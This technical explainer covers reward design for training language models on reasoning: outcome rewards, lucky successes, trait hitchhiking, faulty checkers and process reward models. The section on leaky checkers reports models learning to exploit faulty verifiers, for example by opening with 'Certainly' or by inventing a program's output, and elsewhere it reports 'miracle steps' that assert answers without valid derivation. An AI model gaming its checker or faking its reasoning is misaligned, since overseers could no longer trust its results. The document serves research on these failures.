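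Rewarding right answers never penalises a shortcut that always works. On the pens problem, C's division gives 6 pounds every time, so it does at least as well as valid reasoning and the theorem's main assumption fails. The shortcut can only be penalised on other problems, where dividing the number of pens by the price gives a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from a model's earlier training can produce right answers by coincidence, and that GRPO may then reinforce those biases.

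Ding and colleagues consider right answers from flawed reasoning useful early in training and harmful later. When they penalized these flawed successes as heavily as failures, AIME 2024 scores eventually rose well above the usual method's, but early gains were slower. They therefore gave a sound success 1, a failure −1 and a flawed success 0. While failures outnumber sound successes, the group's mean reward is below zero, so a flawed success has a positive advantage. Once sound successes outnumber failures, the mean rises above zero and the same response is penalized. This shift is in the right direction, provided that the 4-billion-parameter model they trained to detect flaws is accurate.

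### Traits that spread with success

The proof by Wen and colleagues doesn't depend on what "valid" means, so it applies to any property that correlates with right answers. They note that it works equally well with "long" and "short" responses, and use it to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained without worked examples, wrote longer responses as training went on.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general account. They derive for language models the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Give each response a trait score *s*, such as 1 if it uses a shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. The average trait level is E[*s*] before the update and E[ω*s*] after it.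 Probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and the change in the trait level is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{E}[\omega s] - \mathrm{E}[\omega]\,\mathrm{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to become more likely. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change as the model changes, such as the strength of an internal signal. That term is zero for traits readable from the text.

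Suppose an update multiplies each response's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its advantage. In the example with three habits, valid reasoning rises from 30% to about 33.0% of responses, the shortcut rises from 10% to 10.4%, and other invalid reasoning falls from 60% to 56.6%. The equation reproduces the theorem when the trait is validity, and it gives the rule about beating the mean when the trait is the shortcut.

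Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training spreads or suppresses it anyway. To demonstrate hitchhiking, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

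After 100 updates, every model answered 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, changing their answer when the hint changed. In the other runs, changing the hint had almost no effect. The Price equation's estimate of the change in hint copying was within 0.033 of the measured value, averaged across runs, on a scale where 1 means that a model always copies the hint.

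Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, but copying one that is right half the time is better. The results fit the rule that a habit becomes more common when it succeeds more often than the model does on average. However, the model was very small and its responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for working. Copying would help a model less if it could solve the sums reliably. The equation also can't be used to predict a training run, because calculating ω requires the model after the update.

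### Six kinds of lucky success

Real training rarely includes explicit hints. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at how lucky successes arise without them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome rewards, and four annotators studied its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Among the flawed solutions with right answers, they identified six kinds:

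| Kind | Typical example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero, which it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few numbers, then asserts a true rule for all of them | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right result after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
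| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which is true of the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

C's division is a numerical coincidence, and the rhombus solution rests on an unverified assumption. Some kinds of flaw are more serious than others. A skipped check for zero is a lapse in rigour, for which a teacher might take off one mark. A miracle step is more serious because it replaces the reasoning altogether. In one example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then gave the correct pair without deriving it.

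Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to some answers. They had it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other kinds of lucky success.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The problems were also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% on its first attempt even with reasoning. Mang and colleagues think memorized answers from earlier training probably contribute, but they describe the link as a correlation. The model could also reach the right answer within 64 attempts by roughly estimating its size. In either case, an outcome reward reinforces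 both the failed derivation and the jump to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome training does not in general make answers depend more on the written steps.

Models far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model made the same mistakes. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that the smaller model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They found flawed successes in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These were leading models in 2025, and the questions were prone to lucky success, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems or current models.

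### Rewarding the solution with a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with criteria aimed at the known kinds of flaw. A criterion might require a check that a denominator isn't zero, or an explicit link between two steps. The schemes had to allow for any valid method. Gemini also scored a set of example solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which they call a rubric reward model, to predict those scores. Unlike a PRM, it gives the entire response one score, so it doesn't divide credit between steps.

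It detected flawed successes better than the alternatives tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of flaws it catches, was 0.69. An open 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 0.38, and a 4-billion-parameter model given only a list of the six flaws scored 0.55. But 17.6% of the solutions that received the top mark were flawed.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base again with these scores and compared it with the version trained on outcomes. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024 it rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 of the 30 problems to about 19. Ordinary Pass@1024, which requires only a right answer, also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%.

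Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer increased from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions leaving more room for small slips. This trade-off seems reasonable, since a slip in a complete argument is easier to find than a missing argument.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions. The trained model may therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini in particular scores highly. Mang and colleagues checked for this and found that Gemini agreed well with human experts, with an F1 score of 0.90, and didn't favour the rubric-trained model. They didn't test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so it's unclear how much the rubrics contributed.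 The scorer also stayed fixed during training, so it could give low scores to valid approaches that appeared later in training.

### Answers that are easy to guess

The choice of questions also affects how often invalid reasoning succeeds. In the first example, raising the success rate of invalid reasoning from 20% to 50% would cut the average advantage of valid responses from +1.00 to +0.58. Lucky successes would then make up 56% of rewarded responses.

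Multiple-choice questions can easily have this effect. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the chance of a right answer after invalid reasoning as

$$(1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the chance that the model favours the right option for some other reason, such as the others looking absurd. With equal weight on the two terms, four options and *s* = 0.8, invalid reasoning succeeds 52.5% of the time. Increasing the number of options to ten only lowers this to 45%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones more tempting, so that *s* falls to 0.2, lowers it to 22.5%.

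Experiments with MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects, support the emphasis on tempting wrong answers. Guo and colleagues cut each training question to the right answer and one wrong option, then tested the trained models with all ten options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% when the wrong option was the one the model itself chose least often, and 53.2% when it was the one the model chose most often. For Qwen2-7B, the scores were 39.9% and 47.0%.

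Training with all ten options did better still, at 58.6% and 50.1%, but Guo and colleagues think much of the gain came from having the same number of options in training and testing. They also rewrote weak options in medical questions, which raised average accuracy by a little over 3 points for each model. These experiments measured right answers, so they support the theory about lucky success only indirectly.

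### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Computer programs pose a similar difficulty, because a wrong program can pass its tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured the consequences in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main predictions and analyses before the data existed. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version adds about 105 more per task.

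Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests in five runs and the further tests in another five. The two sets of runs were otherwise the same, and every run lasted 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new tasks, models from the two sets differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

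The original tests rewarded some incorrect code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the further tests and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the further tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the further tests, so they received all the positive advantage. Two other model families showed the same pattern.

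Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the further tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests. The errors were specific to particular tasks, and the 55 wrong programs from the most persistent source were all different, so there was no obvious general shortcut to learn. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so there was little learning for the faulty rewards to distort. Larger models and longer runs might behave differently.

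Results can be far worse if one habit fools the checker on every problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, using deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word, and accuracy levelled off below normal. Another checker accepted any response containing "python", so the models learned to write a program and then invent its output. One response gave −33.054 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that accuracy in the "python" case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

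Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat a response that the checker wrongly accepts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the loss of accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought. In the Price equation, the growth of a simple trait likewise depends on its share of responses multiplied by its average advantage.

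Random errors are less dangerous because they don't give extra reward to any particular habit. They mostly slow learning, although Gupta and Joshi found that they can also reduce final accuracy when training time is limited.

Developers can look for some of these faults before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and ran both sets of tests on them. The results predicted which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This works when the errors are already common, but it could miss a trigger that is rare at the start. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

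## How are steps labelled right or wrong?

The rubric scorer that Mang and colleagues trained gives each response a single mark. A PRM scores individual steps, so it has to be trained on labelled steps. Developers get these labels from people, from sampled continuations of the response, or from another language model. The three sources measure different things and can give the same step different labels.

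The table applies them to the pens problem. The continuation counts are illustrative. In this example, a model finishes the response eight times from the step shown, and it identifies the mistake in two of the continuations after B's false discount.

| Step | Human labeller | Continuations that end correctly | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: 4 × 2 = 8 | Positive | 6 of 8 | Valid |
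| B: 8 − 0.25 = 7.75 | Negative | 2 of 8 | Valid, if the judge misses the confusion of pence and per cent |
| C: 12 / 2 = 6 | Negative | 8 of 8 | Probably invalid |
| D: 72 × 0.75 = 54 | No label, because an earlier step was wrong | 0 of 8 | Depends on whether the judge considers the earlier error |

### Labels from people

PRM800K, the dataset used in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, has about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method over another.

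The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step also had to move towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so a valid step with a difficult calculation could be labelled negative. When OpenAI later scored solutions, it treated neutral steps as positive. This removed most of the progress requirement, so the labels came close to marking only whether a step was valid.

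Human labellers make mistakes too. OpenAI accepted labellers who matched its researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions, and kept checking their work afterwards. Labellers in the main phase stopped at the first error, so most failed responses have no labels beyond it.

### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they kept the response up to that step and had a model finish it *N* times. If *c* of the continuations end correctly, there are two possible labels:

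$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

The soft label estimates the chance of success after the step, so the change from one step's label to the next estimates progress. The hard label records whether the model ever reached the answer from that step. Neither label depends directly on whether the step is valid. C's division gets the highest possible value for both labels, and B's false discount gets a hard label of 1 because the model sometimes corrects it.

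An invalid step is more likely to get a good hard label when more continuations are sampled. If the model recovers from an invalid step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of a good label with four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels matched human ones 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more.

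Sampling also mislabels valid steps when the model is too weak to finish the problem reliably. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid opening, all eight continuations will usually fail, as in GRPO's all-wrong groups, and the opening will get a bad label. This is a serious drawback for partial credit, because outcome rewards already give no credit to good prefixes on hard problems.

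Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They sampled continuations from seven models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the resulting labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The match was 63% for the largest model and 66% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A stronger model can finish more of the solutions that are correct so far, but it can probably repair more errors too.

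To catch repaired errors, Xie and colleagues had another model read each successful continuation, and they counted the continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. For labels sampled from one 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with people rose from 61% to 71% when a 14-billion-parameter model did the checking. This check wouldn't help with C's division, because the continuations reach the right answer without correcting it.

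Continuation labels seem to work better on some other tasks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write tests that reveal faults in code, and labels most steps by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it. When the researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand, they changed 46 (10.2%). But reviewing existing labels may produce less disagreement than labelling the steps from scratch.

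### Labels from a language model

A language-model judge reads the problem and the response, then marks each step. Its label records only whether the step looks right to the judge, and doesn't depend on whether some model can finish the solution. The label therefore measures plausibility, which matches validity only as far as the judge is competent.

A step's label also depends on the judge's instructions. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a judge to label the steps of a model that answers questions by searching documents. The researchers labelled 50 responses using the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. They also compared the judge with a stronger model using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, though the last figure is rough because reasoning steps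 made up only 10% of the sample. The judge assessed reasoning steps by whether they provided "new useful information", which a valid step can fail to do.

### Training and testing a PRM

A standard PRM gives each step a score *r* between 0 and 1. If the label *y* is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\big]$$

For a good step, the loss is about 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and about 2.30 if the score is 0.1. Other PRMs, called generative PRMs, write a critique of the step before giving a verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative models are typically better at choosing among responses than score-only models of the same origin, but take longer to run.

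*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a PRM can find the first error. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems that range from GSM8K to olympiad level. The PRM must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there isn't one. If it locates the first error in a share *e* of the flawed solutions and passes a share *s* of the sound ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2es}{e+s}$$

A process reward model (PRM) that marks every step correct scores zero. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

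*PRMBench* (2025) covers more kinds of fault, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. These include redundant steps, contradictions and missing conditions. Its overall score balances performance on valid and invalid steps.

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for both benchmarks. The best general model it compares, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench and 68.8 on PRMBench. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter PRM, which averages ten written analyses of each step, scored 70.4 and 66.8. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, the strongest models now probably do better.

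### What each kind of label teaches

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on each kind of label. They used the same 860,000 responses for continuation labels and judge labels, and about 264,000 examples from PRM800K for human labels. They then tested each PRM on finding errors in ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight responses to problems from seven other test sets.

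| Source of labels | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench, average | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Continuation labels worked well on grade-school problems but badly on olympiad ones. The ranking reversed when the PRMs had to choose among finished responses, although the differences were small. Taking the most common answer did better, at 66.2%.

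The reversal makes sense because choosing from eight is scored only on final answers, so a PRM can lose a point by marking down a lucky success. Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reached correct answers through flawed steps. Of the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels accepted almost all and located the error in only 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for one trained on human labels.

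Zhang and colleagues argue that continuation labels suit a value model, which predicts success, rather than a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct. This seems right, but the labels are still a reasonable choice for predicting which responses will succeed, and a critic estimates much the same thing during training. It is a mistake, though, to treat that prediction as a judgment of whether the step is correct. Liu and colleagues describe some systems that avoid this by scoring correctness and potential separately.

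On Omni-MATH, the judge model that supplied the labels passed 90.9% of sound solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of flawed ones. The PRM trained on its labels was even more lenient, passing 95.4% of sound solutions and locating the first error in 22.3% of flawed ones.

Combining the two automatic methods worked better. Zhang and colleagues kept only the responses for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on this smaller set matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. This filter would probably remove C's division, since its continuations succeed but a competent judge would reject it. B's false discount could remain with the wrong label if the judge missed it and one continuation repaired it.

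After filtering a larger collection in the same way, they trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench and a 72-billion-parameter one that averaged 78.3. The smaller PRM located the error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH lucky successes. Xie and colleagues also improved their PRM by correcting for bad labels. Its score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 when they discounted repaired errors, and to 57.4 when they also replaced labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions.

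### Why PRMs accept invalid steps

Even the filtered PRMs have a bias towards accepting steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, call it overcredit bias. They compared how well several models recognised valid and invalid steps in PRMBench:

| Model | Valid steps recognised | Invalid steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Zhang and colleagues | 95% | 31% |
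| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |

GenPRM errs in the other direction, so overcrediting is common but not universal.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of responses are. A failed response can add many positive labels for the valid steps before its first error, but at most one negative label, because the labeller stops there. A PRM that learned only the average would give every step 0.73 and accept them all. The 14.2% figure doesn't measure the model's normal success rate, because OpenAI deliberately sent labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers.

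To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues developed PRISM, which trains a PRM to compare two possible next steps. Both follow the same opening, and one is valid while the other is not. If the valid step scores *r*⁺ and the invalid one *r*⁻, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

After 4 × 2 = 8, for example, a pair could be 8 × 0.75 = 6 and 8 − 0.25 = 7.75. Cross-entropy would push the two steps' scores towards 1 and 0 separately. The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the scores, which also determines whether reinforcement learning favours one step over the other.

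PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same response as invalid next steps. After 12 / 3 = 4, for example, the step 8 × 0.75 = 6 would count as invalid because the response hasn't yet worked out the price of 8 pounds, even though the step is only premature. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, the extra pairs train for coherence more than validity.

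Training starts with pairs that have a large gap in score and moves to pairs with a small one. It leaves out pairs in which the PRM scores the invalid step higher, because Agrawal and colleagues considered them too difficult to learn from reliably. This excludes some of the most overcredited steps.

| Training | Invalid steps accepted | Valid steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
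| Extra pairs, but each step scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive loss without the extra pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM accepts far fewer invalid steps, but it rejects three times as many valid ones. About 86% of the steps in PRMBench are valid, judging by the precision figures in the same comparison, so PRISM misjudges more steps overall (about 18%, compared with 13% before). Its PRMBench score still rises from 65.5 to 68.0 because the benchmark gives invalid steps extra weight.

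The abstract claims improvements on both benchmarks, but the ProcessBench results are mixed. On MATH, the final version located 72.6% of first errors, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of sound solutions, down from 91.1%. The combined score barely changed on MATH and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. On PRMBench, PRISM offered a better balance of errors across different cut-offs, so it does more than apply a stricter cut-off. But much of its effect was to change which mistakes the PRM makes.

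### A ceiling on choosing the best response

Agrawal and colleagues defend this exchange with a theorem about choosing one response from many. Suppose a share *p* of responses is correct. A scorer accepts all of these, along with a share *a* of the wrong ones, and one accepted response is then chosen at random. Out of *N* responses, the scorer accepts about *pN* correct ones and (1 − *p*)*aN* wrong ones. With enough samples to make at least one acceptance nearly certain, the chance of choosing a correct response approaches

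$$\frac{pN}{pN + (1-p)aN} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)a}$$

*N* cancels, so more samples can't raise this ceiling. If 20% of responses are correct, the ceiling is 0.33 when the scorer accepts half of the wrong ones and 0.71 when it accepts a tenth of them.

Now suppose the scorer also rejects a share *b* of the correct responses. The ceiling becomes

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

When *a* is zero, the ceiling is 1 for any *b* below 1. Rejecting correct responses then only increases the number of samples needed, which is why Agrawal and colleagues consider it the less harmful error. Real scorers make both errors, however, so *b* also affects the ceiling. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct responses lowers the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.56.

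Both *a* and *b* are rates per response, so PRISM's rates per step can't be used in the formula directly. For a rough conversion, suppose every response has ten steps and every wrong response has exactly one invalid step. Suppose also that the scorer accepts a response only if it accepts all ten steps, and that its errors on different steps are independent. The original PRM then accepts 47% of wrong responses and 65% of correct ones, while PRISM accepts 14% of wrong responses and 26% of correct ones. With *p* = 0.2, the ceiling rises from 0.26 to 0.32, a modest gain.

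PRMs can do better than this because they rank responses by score instead of accepting or rejecting them. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, PRISM chose correct responses more often than the original PRM on both mathematics and programming problems. Using PRISM as the reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell slightly on two harder benchmarks.

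The theorem also concerns choosing between finished responses, where wrongly rejecting a step only means drawing an extra sample. In training, a low score for a valid step can make the model less likely to produce that step, which is the problem step labels were meant to solve.

### When a response corrects itself

PRM800K and ProcessBench both assume that a response's first error separates good reasoning from bad. This works less well for reasoning models, which often go back over their own work. Suppose response B continued after its false discount:

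- Each pen therefore costs about 65 pence.
- The discount is 25 per cent, not 25 pence.
- The price is 8 × 0.75 = 6 pounds.

A PRM800K labeller would have stopped at 7.75, before the correction. With continuation labels, the false discount would score well if the model usually corrected it later. A judge could mark the last two steps as valid, but would have to decide how to label the 65 pence, which follows correctly from a wrong figure.

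In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) handle this by distinguishing error propagation, in which later steps build on a mistake, from error cessation, in which the response stops relying on it. Here, the 65 pence propagates the error and the next step ends it. They used a language-model judge to label 1.7 million samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. This gives corrections their own label, but still depends on the judge detecting them.

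Models may correct themselves less often than the length of these responses suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the text after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirmed that answer. The study doesn't settle how often models correct themselves before that first answer, where many corrections to individual steps would occur.

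Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, change what the label describes. Instead of asking whether a step is valid, their PRM estimates the probability that the response contains no unresolved error. For each step *t*, it predicts a probability α that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability β that it repairs faulty reasoning. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning is currently sound, then

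$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose *g* is 0.9 before B's false discount, for which the PRM predicts α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. *g* then falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.19. If the correction has α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, *g* rises to about 0.91. The score recovers when the error is corrected, whereas first-error labelling would give no credit to anything after 7.75.

Gan and colleagues trained this PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of responses labelled only by outcome. It outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search through partial responses and by 2.1% when supplying rewards for reinforcement learning.

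Most PRM800K labels stop at the first error, so the PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from outcomes. A response that makes an error and still ends correctly could have fixed the error or been lucky, and the outcome label is the same in both cases. Gan and colleagues reduced the risk of confusing the two by using responses that a language-model judge had already filtered, but any lucky success that passed the filter would still train the PRM to recognize a repair that didn't happen.

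## What is gained by rewarding the correct opening of a failed response?

Once a judge or PRM has located the first error in a failed response, the training program can give the steps before it some credit. It can either raise the reward for the whole response according to how much of it was sound, or credit only the text before the error. The first option reinforces the error along with the sound steps, because it applies a single reward to the whole response.

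### One score for the whole response

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO), score whole responses. They use the method only for groups in which every answer is wrong, where GRPO learns nothing. A language-model judge compares each response with a reference solution and finds the first error. If a share *s* of the steps comes before that error, the response earns

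$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(s - \gamma))}$$

where β sets how steeply the reward rises and γ is the share at which it reaches 0.5. The paper gives the two values as 10 and 0.5 without making it clear which is which. Since *s* can't exceed 1, β = 10 and γ = 0.5 is the more sensible reading.

Suppose a model attempts the pens problem twice and writes B and D. Two of B's three steps are valid, so B earns 0.84. D's first step is wrong, so D earns 0.007. GRPO's normalization turns these rewards into +1 and −1. B's valid opening becomes more likely, but so does its false discount, because every token in B receives the same +1. In a group of two, the better failure gets +1 even if it is only slightly better.

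Chen and colleagues prove that the method can speed up learning anyway, in a problem with two steps. The model has probability *p* of getting the first step right and probability *q* of then getting the second one right. The judge makes no mistakes, each group has two responses, and a response with only the first step right earns half a point. An average update raises the log-odds of each correct step by these amounts:

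| | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|
| First step | *p*(1 − *p*)*q* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Second step | *pq*(1 − *q*) | *p*²*q*(1 − *q*) |

Under SGPO, the model can learn the first step without getting the second one right. But it learns the second step more slowly, for the same reason that B's false discount gains credit. A response that gets only the first step right scores higher than one that fails immediately, so the reward also reinforces its wrong second step. Faster learning of the first step more than makes up for this. If *p* and *q* both start at 50%, one update raises the chance of solving the problem from 25% to 29.0% under SGPO and 28.2% under GRPO, and SGPO stays ahead after every later update.

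Chen and colleagues trained five models on past AIME problems, using the judge only in the first three of 12 passes through the data. SGPO's average score on nine benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than GRPO's. The 2.5-point gain comes from the best-tuned runs of one 7-billion-parameter model. With a different judge, that model averaged 64.9% over four runs with SGPO, compared with 63.7% for GRPO. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect little benefit when responses go wrong early.

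To test more directly whether failures contain something worth learning, they also trained two larger models only on groups in which all six responses were wrong. Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 1.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Training only on correct responses raised them by 0.7 and 1.4 points.

Some responses in the main experiments failed because they reached the 8,192-token limit in the middle of sound reasoning. The stronger models averaged about 6,000 tokens per response. Rewarding the whole of such an unfinished response does little harm, because it has no error to reinforce.

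### Credit that stops at the first error

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which *Save the Good Prefix* introduced in January 2026, gives different credit to the text before and after the first error. It places a reward α at the end of the good prefix, and every token up to that point inherits it. Token *t* of response *i* therefore has the value

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

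The program averages these values over the tokens of each response to get *A*₁ to *A*<sub>G</sub>, and then subtracts the mean for the group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(A_1, \dots, A_G)$$

The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can be tiny when failed responses earn similar amounts of partial credit. Dividing by such a small number would inflate the advantages. For stronger models, the method also raises any negative advantage in the rewarded prefix to zero.

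In the pens example, suppose α is 0.5, all steps have the same length, and the whole good prefix is rewarded. A and C each average 1. B averages 0.33 because two of its three steps are worth 0.5, and D averages 0. The group mean is 0.583.

| Text | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO | VPPO with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all steps | +0.5 | +0.417 | +0.417 |
| B, two valid steps | −0.5 | −0.083 | 0 |
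| B, false discount | −0.5 | −0.583 | −0.583 |
| C, lucky division | +0.5 | +0.417 | +0.417 |
| D, all steps | −0.5 | −0.583 | −0.583 |

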